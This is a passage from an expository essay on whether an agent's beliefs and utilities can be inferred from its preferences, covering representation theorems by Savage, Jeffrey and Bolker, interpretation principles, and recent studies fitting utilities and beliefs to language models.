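In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For the proof, it is enough to choose a planner that ignores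 the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

Applied to the traveller, their argument allows all of these pairs:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Weighs risks and costs, with some human errors | Reaching the other side safely is good |
| Always does what the traveller does, whatever the rewards | Nothing matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the traveller does, 0 for anything else |
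| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the traveller does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what the planner in the first row would do if every reward changed sign | Reaching the other side safely is bad |

Choosing the simplest pair that fits does little to favour the first row over the absurd pairs in the middle three, which are almost as simple as a fitting pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to add that nothing matters, or that the traveller is rewarded for whatever they do.

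They also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than these because it has to specify human biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, but the last row is a problem even if it is false, since reversing the signs of both planner and reward barely lengthens the program. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the traveller wants to arrive safely or is trying to drown and failing. This result depends on using a programming language in which these steps are short, as they seem to be in ordinary languages.

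Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, and show that watching the agent in more environments need not remove this ambiguity. Assuming that the traveller plans well would rule out the description in which the traveller is trying to drown. The same assumption would rule out neither of the rival descriptions in Savage's theory, because both already maximise expected utility.

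People nevertheless routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Philosophers' principles of interpretation are attempts to state such assumptions.

### Mistaken beliefs with known goals

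In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) fixed the goal and inferred the beliefs. They gave people tasks with known rewards and attributed the participants' errors to mistaken beliefs about how their actions affected the world. They assumed that people tend to choose actions that would work well if their beliefs were true, and looked for the beliefs that made the observed actions most probable.

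One task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs, because someone steering towards a target could believe that every button leads straight there. With several targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain how the person steers towards all of them. In one simulation, the method correctly inferred that a user thought the arrow keys set an object's velocity, although they actually controlled its acceleration.

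They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. A computer assistant used these inferred beliefs to work out where the player expected each action to lead, then substituted an action that would really lead there. With the assistant, players landed much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

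The inferred beliefs were clearly useful, but the players may not have held them. A player who knew the true speed but reacted too slowly might make the same mistakes. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could help players regardless of what they believed.

Reddy and colleagues report that learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult without known rewards. In a simulation, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

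### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who knows an agent's goal may not be able to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, even if the agent has correct beliefs about familiar ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that chooses between two treatments to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. The system correctly predicts how each treatment works in the hospital where it trained. The observer wants to know which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had.

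| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on another set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything that happened in training. They differ about how the other 60% of patients would respond if their blood pressure changed, which was never observed in training. Given the observer's evidence, the AI could believe that treatment B is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40.

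This ambiguity comes from limited data. Bellot and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the AI also has correct beliefs about other environments that the observer has seen. The observer can sometimes rule out a decision, especially if the new condition was common in training. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the observer doesn't know the AI's real goal and can't assume it is related to the measured one.

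### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers now apply these methods to language models, whose goals nobody wrote down. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The question presented the descriptions as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted an average utility and a variance to each description. The larger the gap between two averages relative to the variances, the more consistently the model should choose the description with the higher average.

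The largest models' choices were highly coherent. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some fitted values were disturbing. In GPT-4o's, for example, one Japanese life appeared to be worth about ten American lives.

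The fitted utilities do not separate a model's values from its beliefs. The question is about what each observation implies, so the answers resemble Jeffrey's desirabilities, which depend on what else the agent expects to be true. A model might choose news of lives saved in one country partly because it takes the news as a sign of better medical care there. The apparent exchange rate between lives would then reflect that expectation as well as the model's values.

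Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. When the probabilities were stated, as in a 50% chance of $100, the more capable models valued the lottery closer to the average of its prizes. This test assumes that a model uses the stated probabilities. In other questions the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by individual candidates. The more capable models again came closer to the average. But Bolker's equations preserve this averaging, so passing the election test alone would not show which probabilities a model uses.

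Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities also motivate models. In seven models, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their work won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

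Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences don't act as incentives. But a model's incentive to write a better essay depends on the product of how much the outcome matters to it and how much a better essay would raise the chance of that outcome. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure whether the models believed in the sponsor, and a model that didn't would have no reason to try harder. The models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful, which outright disbelief can't easily explain, though training against harmful requests might have that effect whether or not a model believed in the sponsor.

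Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address the problem by asking models for their probabilities before inferring their values. In four medical tasks, models reported how likely a patient was to have a condition and separately decided whether to diagnose it. Suppose a model starts to diagnose a disease when it reports a probability of 20%. If that is the probability it acts on, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it is really acting on a probability of 33%, it treats a missed case as only twice as bad. Yamin and colleagues found that their results changed little when they varied how they asked for probabilities. This is reassuring, but the check would not detect a bias shared by all the wordings.

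Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief per case could explain a model's answers to many different questions. They asked models 16 questions per case about 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred the degree of belief from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time.

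This is good evidence that something like a belief connects the models' answers. But Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if nothing restricted how it determined the answers. They therefore require that a higher degree of belief always make a given decision more likely, or always less likely, and they set the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states are correct reports of its belief on average. Suppose a model is told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, so it should order a test when the probability of disease is at least 33%, but it orders one whenever it states a probability of at least 20%. Its answers fit two explanations. It may believe that the odds of disease are twice as high as it states, or it may treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm.

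## Do two equivalent representations describe two different minds?

Two formulas that fit all of an agent's preferences may describe different opinions, or they may differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. If only the notation differs, both formulas describe the same opinions, and an observer does not have to decide which is correct.

### Belief on a scale from 1 to 10

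Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, considered replacing every probability *p* with the number *b* = 9*p* + 1. An impossible event then gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. To keep the preferences the same, he also changed the rule for combining belief with utility, so that we multiply each utility by *b* − 1 instead of by *p*. For the first umbrella agent, this gives:

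| | Usual numbers | Zynda's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rain | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Belief in dry weather | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Belief in "rain or dry" | 1 | 10 |
| Value of leaving the umbrella | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 1.8 × (−10) + 7.2 × 0 = −18 |
| Value of carrying it | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1 | 1.8 × (−1) + 7.2 × (−1) = −9 |

Each act's value is nine times what it was, so the ranking doesn't change. But the new numbers break a law of probability. Rain and dry weather can't both occur, so the number for "rain or dry" should be 2.8 + 8.2 = 11, but it is 10.

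Zynda concluded that an agent we can represent as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. This threatens the argument from rational preferences to probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The philosopher Alan Hájek objected to that argument in 2008, asking why we should privilege the probabilities when Zynda's numbers fit the same preferences.

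Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, show that Christensen's attempt to repair the argument fails for the same reason. He added the norm that someone who is more confident of *B* than of *A* ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on *B*. But any numbers that put events in the same order as *p* satisfy this norm. One of their examples is 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which turns 0.2 into −0.75 and 0.8 into 3.

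A natural response is that all these numbers are different notations for the same beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the scale from 0 to 1 as a notational convention. It is hard to explain why believing something to degree 7 would be irrational without first explaining what that would mean.

Hájek anticipated this response and replied, in what he called a perhaps "flat-footed" way, that probabilism is by definition about functions that obey the probability axioms, and *b* doesn't. Elliott (2026) answers in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that beliefs are states of a person, not functions. Probabilism requires only that some probability function represent those states accurately, and *b* could represent them accurately too. Hájek's reply works only if at most one set of numbers can be correct, which few people would accept for lengths or temperatures.

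Elliott seems to be right about *b*. But rival descriptions can't all differ only in notation. If they did, thinking rain 50% likely would be no different from thinking it 80% likely, as long as the utilities compensated for the change in probability.

### Are beliefs anything beyond preferences?

Constructivists accept that consequence. They hold that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities and utilities are a way of describing patterns in them. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". If so, two representations of one ranking have the same content, even if their numbers differ. Mrs. Smith would have nothing more to learn about how likely her husband thinks she is to survive once she knew how he would bet.

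Realists hold that degrees of belief are psychological facts that help to cause preferences and don't reduce to them. To show that a person's preferences need not match his beliefs and desires, Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain action would put her there, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, a representation theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

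A constructivist can reply that the story makes no sense, because nobody could have Moriarty's beliefs and desires along with Holmes's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes a strict connection between beliefs, desires and preferences, and they ask what supports that assumption.

The constructivist's claim could be an empirical one about people, but the evidence is against it. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A constructivist could limit the claim to people whose preferences obey every axiom. But nobody has studied such people, so there is no evidence for the narrower claim either, and some of them might have state-dependent utilities.

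Alternatively, the connection could be a definition. "Belief" would then be a new technical term that applies to hardly anyone, because hardly anyone obeys the axioms. The advice to maximise expected utility would also be empty, since anyone who has beliefs in this sense already follows it.

These objections are strong against using a theorem to say what belief is. They don't show that preferences are poor evidence of belief, and Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, tries to preserve that role with much weaker axioms. Neth cites an experiment in which most people chose the worse of these two lotteries:

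| Lottery | Prizes and chances |
|---|---|
| Better | 5% chance of $12, 5% chance of $14, 90% chance of $96 |
| Worse | 10% chance of $12, 5% chance of $90, 85% chance of $96 |

The first lottery gives at least as good a chance as the second of winning any given sum or more. People who choose the second violate expected utility theory, but it would be strange to conclude that they have no degrees of belief.

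Neth's axioms apply only to simple bets that offer the same two prizes on different events. They ensure that the agent's choices between these bets follow de Finetti's axioms for comparing probabilities. Given enough events, these choices fix a single probability function, even for someone who chooses badly between complicated lotteries or can't compare most options. An adviser could therefore work out a person's probabilities from simple bets and use them to improve that person's harder decisions, so the advice would no longer be empty.

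Neth's theorem can serve as a definition or as a method of measurement, but Neth favours a position between constructivism and realism. On this view, it is a psychological fact that someone thinks one event more likely than another, and the numbers are only a way to describe such comparisons. Zynda had explored a similar idea. Meacham and Weisberg object that it leaves out how much more likely a person thinks something is. We barely need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take longer, presumably because the two degrees of belief are closer together.

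This objection has less force against Neth's version, which assumes that the agent can compare events with very fine divisions of the possibilities. "Three times as likely" can then mean "as likely as three separate events together, each as likely as this one". A more serious problem is that Neth still infers the comparisons from bets. Like Savage's method, Neth's would therefore misjudge the version of Mr. Smith who would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death.

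### Elliott's test

A realist has to say which differences between representations reflect differences in what is represented. Elliott begins with length. We normally measure length so that the numbers add when we join rods end to end, so rods of 2 and 3 metres make a rod of 5 metres. We could instead assign each rod the number 2 raised to its length in metres. The two rods would then have the numbers 4 and 8, and the joined rod would have 4 × 8 = 32. The rods themselves are unchanged, although we multiply their numbers instead of adding them.

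Laws about length have to change with the notation. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is a constant times the distance stretched. On the multiplying scale, an unstretched spring has the number 1 instead of 0, so the old formula would wrongly assign it a nonzero force. Rewriting the formula corrects this without changing the physics. In conference slides on the same work, Elliott adds that two good measures of length need not even rank rods in the same numerical order, since one could give longer rods smaller numbers.

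Zynda's example works in the same way. The rule about *b* − 1 is the expected utility formula rewritten for a new scale of belief. To distinguish such cases from real differences, Elliott compares whole theories, each of which covers every combination of beliefs and utilities that it allows an agent to have. In the simplest case, two theories are equivalent if they meet the following conditions:

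- **Independent parts.** Each theory has the same number of separate factors, such as belief and utility, and any permitted belief function can go with any permitted utility function.
- **Conversion value by value.** A one-to-one rule converts each factor in one theory into its counterpart in the other, and the rule looks only at the number. If it turns 0.2 into 2.8 for one event, it does so for every event and every agent.
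- **The same preferences.** Every combination in one theory yields the same ranking of acts as its converted counterpart.

Two descriptions of an agent then have the same content if they correspond under such a conversion. Zynda's example passes. The rule 9*p* + 1 converts every probability, utilities stay as they are, and any beliefs can still go with any utilities. Elliott's other examples, applied to the agent who thinks rain is 20% likely, come out as follows:

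| New numbers for rain and dry weather | What else changes | Same beliefs as 20% and 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 (ten times the probability) | Nothing | Yes |
| 2.8 and 8.2 (Zynda's scale) | Multiply utilities by *b* − 1 | Yes |
| 1.58 and 6.31 (10 to the power of the probability) | Raise each number to the power of the utility, then multiply the results | Yes |
| 0.45 and 0.89 (square root of the probability) | The agent squares these numbers before using them, because of its attitude to risk | No |
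| 0.5 and 0.5 | Utilities are 0.4 times as large in rain and 1.6 times as large in dry weather | No |

The square-root description includes a risk function, in this case squaring. Some theories use risk functions to describe people who give too much or too little weight to unlikely outcomes. The usual description attributes no such attitude to the agent, so the two descriptions differ psychologically. One could instead treat the square-root numbers and the squaring together as what the usual description calls belief. Elliott replies that this would still be a more detailed account of the agent, with the square-root numbers as only one component of its beliefs.

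In the state-dependent case, the original probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.5, so no one-to-one rule can convert them. Elliott's argument doesn't depend on that, however. We can choose an example in which the probabilities do convert:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 60% | 80% |
| Probability of dry weather | 40% | 20% |
| Utility of a prize in rain | 10 | 7.5 |
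| Utility of the prize in dry weather | 10 | 20 |
| Value of a bet on rain | 6 | 6 |
| Value of a bet on dry weather | 4 | 4 |

A rule that turns 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.2, and leaves 0 and 1 alone, converts all the probabilities. But the utility of 10 has to become 7.5 in rain and 20 in dry weather, so no rule that depends only on the number can convert the utilities. The second description therefore isn't the first in another notation. The same is true whenever we reweight the states unequally.

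Only the requirement that the conversion work value by value excludes the following code, which is the same for all agents. We multiply every probability of rain by 4/3 and every probability of dry weather by 1/2, rescale the results to total 1, and multiply utilities by 3/4 in rain and by 2 in dry weather. Every agent keeps its preferences, and any beliefs can still be combined with any utilities.

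The exclusion is reasonable if we want to know what the numbers mean as decision theorists normally use them. Someone who announced the code in advance could write "80%" for an agent who thinks rain is 60% likely without misleading anyone. An observer who says, without any code, that the agent thinks rain is 80% likely makes a different claim. Elliott also acknowledges that the full version of the test depends on a natural way of matching items in the two theories, and that contrived matchings might support other equivalences. The test therefore still requires some judgement about what counts as the same quantity.

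Elliott's examples all use Savage's framework. The test is harder to apply in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, because desirabilities already average over the agent's beliefs and so can't be combined with arbitrary probabilities. But the value-by-value condition still gives a clear result for the agent waiting for news. Good and bad news each have a probability of 30% in the first description, but 45% and 15% in the second, and no rule that looks only at the value can turn 30% into both. The desirabilities can be converted, since 1 stays at 1 and −1 becomes −3, so only the probabilities prevent us from treating Bolker's equations as a change of notation.

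### Evidence for one description over another

Elliott's test shows that a 60% belief in rain differs from an 80% belief even when the utilities compensate, but it doesn't show which belief an agent has. To find out, a realist has to look for something that the agent's present preferences don't settle, and about which we would expect different things under the two descriptions.

One approach is to change the agent's beliefs without changing its utilities, which should be possible if the two are independent causes of preference. Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries do this by stipulating the chance of each state, provided the agent accepts those chances and its utilities stay the same.

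A constructivist could also accept this evidence by saying that an agent's beliefs are fixed partly by the preferences it would have in other circumstances. The 60% and 80% descriptions would then no longer be equivalent. That makes constructivism more plausible, but it gives up the idea that beliefs summarize the agent's actual ranking. It also doesn't help with Holmes unless his new beliefs would show in his preferences under different circumstances.

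Realists can appeal to evidence other than choices. Meacham and Weisberg, following Christensen, point out that beliefs affect fear and anger as well as action, and that perception and memory affect beliefs. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely should be more surprised by a dry day than someone who thinks it is 60% likely. But a person may also react strongly to a dry day because a prize depends on the weather, so we would still have to separate what the person expected from what they wanted, as with choices.

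### Lewis and Davidson on interpretation

Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974), in separate papers called "Radical Interpretation", asked how we could work out what a person believes, wants and means if we started without knowing any of it. Both thought that a good interpretation must make the person reasonable as well as fit their behaviour. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should find a speaker's beliefs largely consistent, and true by the interpreter's own standards. In Lewis's version, the interpreter considers what someone with the person's life history and evidence ought to believe and want, and allows for mistakes that such a history would explain.

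These principles can distinguish between the two descriptions in the last table, which the preferences alone could not do. Suppose the agent has recorded the weather for years and it has rained on 60% of days. On the first description, the agent's beliefs fit this evidence. On the second, the agent overestimates the chance of rain and also values any prize nearly three times as much in dry weather. That difference in value might make sense for a day at the beach, but it would need an explanation for cash.

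Charity is much less helpful when the descriptions are similar. The agent's bets also fit a 62% belief in rain, if it values prizes about 9% more in dry weather than in rain. A person with the same weather records could easily overestimate the chance of rain slightly and slightly prefer spending money in the sun. Neither description is unreasonable, so the principles leave a range of possible probabilities. The range will be wider for one-off events such as elections, where reasonable people with the same evidence disagree.

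Charity can also lead an interpreter to the wrong description. Mr. Smith's bets fit a 2/3 belief that his wife will survive her operation, with money worth the same to him either way. They also fit a 1/2 belief, with money worth half as much to him if she dies. If half of all patients survive this operation, a charitable interpreter would choose the second description, since money would understandably matter less to a widower. But Mr. Smith may be unable to face the real odds and may actually believe that her chance is 2/3. Lewis could allow for this if Mr. Smith's history or behaviour showed that he was prone to wishful thinking. Without such evidence, the interpreter would attribute the wrong belief to him.

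Whether there is a fact to get wrong depends on how we understand the principles. A realist can treat them as evidence. People's beliefs usually fit what they have seen, because what they see largely causes those beliefs, so an interpreter who assumes a good fit will usually be right. The principles then help to find a fact that exists independently of them, and Mr. Smith is an exception.

Davidson and Lewis made the stronger claim that for a person to have a belief is, roughly, for the best interpretation of that person to include it. A critic could use Meacham and Weisberg's dilemma to object that this merely redefines belief. Interpretationists have a better answer than constructivists do, because the ordinary concept of belief already involves responding to evidence as well as guiding action, so they aren't introducing a new term that applies to almost nobody.

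Still, an interpreter has to decide how much an odd desire counts against an interpretation compared with a badly supported belief. One interpreter might say that an agent misjudges the weather, and another that the agent is peculiarly fond of winning money in dry weather. If nothing about the agent or our ordinary concept of belief settles which fault is worse, an interpreter who chooses a weighting is stipulating the answer.

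Lewis was optimistic that this would not happen. He thought that if two very different interpretations both satisfied every known principle perfectly, we had not yet found all the principles. Davidson expected some indeterminacy to remain and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. By Elliott's test, that comparison fits Zynda's two scales but not the 60% and 62% descriptions of the agent who bets on rain, because no change of scale turns one into the other.

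## Which parts of an agent's goal are the same in every representation?

An observer who can't tell whether an agent thinks rain is 60% or 62% likely can still rely on anything implied by both descriptions of the agent. In Savage's theory, the agent's comparisons between prizes in the rain are the same in every rival description, and so are its comparisons between prizes in dry weather, but the descriptions can differ on whether a prize is worth more in the rain or in dry weather. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, rival descriptions give the same ranking of which news the agent would rather hear, but can differ on how much better it considers one piece of news than another.

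### Within a state and between states

Suppose an agent gains 7 units of utility from $50 and 10 from $100, whether or not it rains, and thinks rain is 50% likely. An observer can describe it as 80% confident of rain by multiplying its utilities in the rain by 0.625 and its utilities in dry weather by 2.5.

| | Rain 50% likely | Rain 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from $50 and from $100 in the rain | 7 and 10 | 4.375 and 6.25 |
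| Gain from $50 and from $100 in dry weather | 7 and 10 | 17.5 and 25 |
| Gain from $50 as a share of the gain from $100, in either weather | 70% | 70% |
| Gain from $100 in the rain × probability of rain | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from $100 in dry weather × probability of dry weather | 5 | 5 |

The last three rows are the same in both descriptions. In general, the ranking of acts fixes the utilities within each non-null state, except for their zero and unit. It also fixes the product of probability and utility difference in every state, up to a single factor common to all states. It doesn't determine whether that product is large because the state is likely or because the utility difference is large.

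The agent's caution about money stays the same too. Economists measure caution with the Arrow–Pratt index, −*u*″/*u*′, which divides the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls by that value. Multiplying utility by a constant multiplies both parts of the fraction by that constant, so the index doesn't change.

Baccelli points out that most decision theorists require only this of a measure of utility. In that sense, choices reveal an agent's desires but not its beliefs. Null states are an exception, because utilities there can be anything. Baccelli compares utilities in different states to the utilities of different people. An economist might learn that Ann and Bob each get 70% as much utility from one slice of cake as from two, without learning which of them enjoys cake more.

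However, this leaves out some of the desires people care about most. The wife in Tsakas's example wants her paralysed husband to recover, but a state-independent description of her bets treats her as indifferent to whether he does. Tsakas shows that once an observer knows her beliefs, her ordinary choices also determine her utilities, and uses these utilities to define a preference between states. Any such definition needs a rule for comparing the zero of utility in one state with the zero in another. Her choices can't supply this rule, because adding 1,000 to the utility of everything that happens if he recovers raises the value of all her bets by the same amount and leaves her choices unchanged.

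### What stays fixed in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

In Jeffrey's theory, agents rank propositions such as "my husband recovers" directly, so a wife who wants her husband to recover wants this in every representation of her preferences. More generally, whether a proposition would be good news, bad news or neither is the same in every representation.

The outcomes the agent cares about can also be the same in every representation. In Savage's theory, an observer has to guess these outcomes before building the model. Samet and Schmeidler, who assume there are finitely many, show how to find them from the agent's ranking of propositions. "The paper needs revision" is an outcome for their researcher because no further detail, such as who handles the paper, makes it better or worse. "Alice handles the paper" isn't an outcome, because learning that the paper also needs revision changes how desirable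 it is. The same propositions are equally desirable in every representation, so the outcomes are the same too.

With the desirability of the tautology at 0, Bolker's equations also preserve the products *P*(*X*)·*V*(*X*), up to scale, and the probabilities of neutral propositions.

Broome uses both facts to study how a group's preferences can depend on its members' preferences. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if the members and the group all obey expected utility theory, and the group prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the group's utility can be written as the sum of the members' utilities. Broome shows that in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, similar conditions make the group's products a weighted sum of the members' products. The group and its members must also agree about the probability of any proposition that every member considers neutral. But Bolker's equations can't always make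 their other probabilities agree, and when they can't, Harsanyi's conclusion about utilities can fail. To guarantee that conclusion, Broome assumes that the members' preferences are independent of one another and unbounded in both directions, which makes everyone's probabilities unique.

### The cross-ratio

Bolker's equations can change the ratio between two differences in desirability. The agent waiting for news minds bad news as much as it enjoys good news in the first description, but three times as much in the second. To find a fact about desirabilities alone that goes beyond their order and survives these changes, we need to compare four of them. The cross-ratio of the desirabilities of *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* is

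[(*V*(*A*) − *V*(*C*))·(*V*(*B*) − *V*(*D*))] / [(*V*(*A*) − *V*(*D*))·(*V*(*B*) − *V*(*C*))]

Let the four propositions be good news, neutral news, bad news and "good or neutral". Good news has desirability 1 and neutral news has desirability 0 in both descriptions. Bad news has desirability −1 in the first description and −3 in the second, and "good or neutral" has 3/7 in the first and 9/17 in the second.

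- First description: (2 × −3/7) / (4/7 × 1) = −1.5
- Second description: (4 × −9/17) / (8/17 × 3) = −1.5

The cross-ratio of any four propositions with different desirabilities is the same in every representation. Bolker's equations multiply the difference between *V*(*X*) and *V*(*Y*) by 1 + *c* and divide it by (1 + *cV*(*X*))·(1 + *cV*(*Y*)). These factors cancel because each proposition appears once in the cross-ratio's numerator and once in its denominator. Photographs also preserve the cross-ratio. Evenly spaced fence posts look closer together as they get farther away, but any four of them have the same cross-ratio in the picture as on the ground.

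The 1.5 in this example is also a ratio of stakes weighted by probability. Good news is 2 units better than bad news and has a probability of 0.3, while neutral news is 1 unit better and has a probability of 0.4, so the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the second description, the products are 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which have the same ratio. As in Savage's theory, the ranking fixes the ratio of the products but not the individual probabilities and stakes.

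| | Savage's theory, if utility may depend on the state | Jeffrey–Bolker theory, with the tautology at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | Ratios of utility differences within a non-null state | Cross-ratios of desirabilities |
| Fixed products | Probability × utility difference, up to one common factor | Probability × desirability, up to one common factor |
| Fixed beliefs | Every non-null state has a probability above zero | Probabilities of neutral propositions, and odds between equally desirable ones |
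| Open | Probabilities of states, and how a gain in one state compares with a gain in another | Probabilities of good and bad news, and ratios of desirability differences |
| Numbers the observer can choose | *n* − 1 for *n* non-null states | One, or none if desirability is unbounded in both directions |

### Why only one number is free

The difference in the last row comes from what the agent ranks. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 50% likely, values a prize at 10 in any weather, and doesn't care about the weather itself. One of Jeffrey's agents with these attitudes is indifferent between the news "it rains and I win the prize" and the news "it stays dry and I win the prize". Reweighting to make rain 80% likely would change the value of the first to 6.25 and the second to 25, which wrongly implies that the agent prefers the second.

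Savage's agent never compares the news that it will rain with the news that it will be dry. Every act has an outcome in each case, and choosing an act doesn't affect the weather. Jeffrey's agent does rank news about states, and these comparisons restrict how an observer can change the probabilities.

For the agent waiting for news, an observer who assigns good news a probability of 45% must assign 40% to neutral news and 15% to bad news. If the three pieces of news were states in Savage's theory, the observer could assign them 45%, 50% and 5%, or any other positive probabilities that add up to 100%.

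Bolker and Jeffrey say that other theories fix more because they start from more preferences, but this explanation works only if we also assume state-independent utility. Without that assumption, Savage's agent still ranks every gamble, including the impossible ones, but this ranking leaves more of the agent's beliefs undetermined than the ranking in Jeffrey's theory does. The number of comparisons seems to matter less than whether any of them compares one state with another.

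### Why updating does not separate the descriptions

As the forecast of rain illustrated, rival descriptions still agree after the agent learns something. To prove this for Savage's theory, suppose that *p* and *u* represent the agent's ranking and that *q* and *v* are a reweighted pair, so that *q*(*s*)·*v*(*x*, *s*) = *p*(*s*)·*u*(*x*) in every state. The agent then learns that a non-null event *E* has occurred. Conditionalization drops the states outside *E* and divides the remaining probabilities by the probability of *E*. With all sums taken over the states in *E*, the second pair gives an act *f* the value

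Σ *q*(*s*)·*v*(*f*(*s*), *s*) / *q*(*E*) = [*p*(*E*) / *q*(*E*)] · Σ *p*(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)) / *p*(*E*)

This is the value from the first pair multiplied by *p*(*E*)/*q*(*E*). That ratio is positive and the same for every act, so both pairs rank all acts in the same order.

The proof for Jeffrey's theory is even shorter. After the agent learns *E*, the desirability of *X* equals the earlier desirability of "*X* and *E*". The two representations already ranked "*X* and *E*" and "*Y* and *E*" in the same order, because both propositions were in the original ranking. They therefore rank *X* and *Y* in the same order afterwards, and the same argument applies to anything the agent learns later.

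However, learning can change which beliefs the ranking fixes. In every representation of the agent waiting for news, neutral news initially has a probability of 40%. If the agent learns that the news isn't good, this probability rises to 0.4/0.7, or 57%, in the first description and to 0.4/0.55, or 73%, in the second. Neutral news is now good news by comparison, because the only alternative is bad news, so the ranking no longer fixes its probability.

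### Probability as a measure of caring

Vladimir Nesov concluded from the freedom in Jeffrey's theory that probability is as much a part of preference as utility is. One of his observations explains why. We can change the zero and unit of the first description so that the three pieces of news have utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and then multiply by their probabilities:

| News | Probability | Utility | Product |
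|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bad | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The products are the probabilities in the second description, so one observer could call 0.45 the share of total value that comes from good news, and another the probability of good news.

An agent's preferences can still rule out some probabilities. Suppose it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, and no two of them can be true together. If it thinks all three are equally likely, it must prefer "*A* or *C*" to "*B* or *C*". If it instead prefers "*B* or *C*" to "*A* or *C*", it can't think all three are equally likely, whatever its utilities.

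*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, reaches a similar view by a different route. Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers four things they could mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
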